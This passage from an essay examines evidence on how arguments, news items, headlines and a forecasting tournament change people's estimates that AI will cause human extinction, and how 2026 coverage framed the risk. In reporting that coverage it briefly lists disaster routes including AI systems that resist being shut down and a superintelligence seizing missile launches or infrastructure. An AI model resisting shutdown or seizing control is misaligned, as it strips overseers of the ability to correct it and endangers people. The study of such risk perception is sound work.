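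The answer format also affected people's estimates. They changed their estimates more often with a slider than with buttons or a text box, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. With buttons, they gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because options such as "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. A study of vivid stories would need to use the same answer format in every group. Otherwise, researchers could mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the story.

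In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. This fits support theory, in which counterarguments strengthen the alternative to extinction. The pollsters thought the counterarguments caused the fall, because estimates rose overall in later polls that left them out. They did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, but the change of direction suggests that the balance between arguments and counterarguments in a text can matter more than the particular argument it makes.

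News items produced a larger rise than the arguments did. Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands, according to *Paper summary* by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

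Georgiadis had no control group either, so some of the rise may come from people guessing what she hoped to find. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. Imagery could explain the difference, but the videos and articles were different news items and also varied in speakers, length and facts. Musolff and colleagues presented the same kind of material in text and video. Irrelevant stories had a somewhat larger effect on video, but the extra effect of a story over a bare recommendation did not differ significantly between the two formats.

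The strongest evidence that media coverage can change these judgments comes from three experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

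The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such catastrophes. On a 1-to-5 scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6–7% of the scale's range. On a 1-to-10 scale, they rose by 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and this increase was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, the ratings on the shorter scale show that the headlines had an effect. But the question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and someone can become more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe without thinking it will. And because the control group read nothing about AI, the comparison can't separate the effect of vivid language from the effect of learning that experts are worried.

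### Four months of argument

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had far more time to change their minds than the Harvard audience did. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament's four stages rewarded people both for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate. Yet Karger and colleagues report that after four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters, "neither side materially moved the other's views".

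The specialists' response resembles the Harvard result, where people with expert knowledge hardly changed their answers. The specialists had probably heard most of the arguments before. That explanation fits the superforecasters less well, since many of them were not specialists in AI. If the case for extinction were strong evidence that people hadn't heard, four months of hearing it should have raised their estimates. They may have understood the case and found it weak, or they may have been reluctant to give up a figure they had already defended.

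The forecasters also heard from both sides, whereas the news items in Georgiadis's surveys mainly warned of the danger, so a one-sided story might still have swayed the forecasters. Their smaller changes weren't necessarily more reasonable either, since people can ignore good evidence as well as resist a misleading story.

### Ten per cent and a list of routes

General and specific descriptions of AI extinction circulated together in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* printed this and similar figures and listed routes to disaster, including biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and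 systems that resist being shut down. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* described a superintelligent system that might cut off water and power or take over missile launches.

"AI could kill all humans" is a packed description, and the list of routes partly unpacks it. Saying that a system takes over missile launches and so kills everyone adds detail. Readers saw all of these together, and no randomly assigned group saw the figure without the routes, so we can't tell from the coverage whether the routes made extinction seem more likely. The researchers' figures aren't evidence of such an effect either, because the researchers gave them before the journalists listed the routes.

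A test might find that the list of routes raises the judged probability, as the list of flea species did when it gave no percentages. But newspaper readers have good reason to doubt a figure for extinction, whereas participants in the flea experiment had no reason to doubt the total risk they read. Geoffrey Hinton has given a figure of 10–20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that he told CNN anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

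The event and the deadline attached to the number also varied between accounts. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Hubinger's figure was for the next decade, but the Los Angeles Times's summary gave more than 10% for "this decade", apparently combining his figure with Coxon's warning about the end of the decade. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030.
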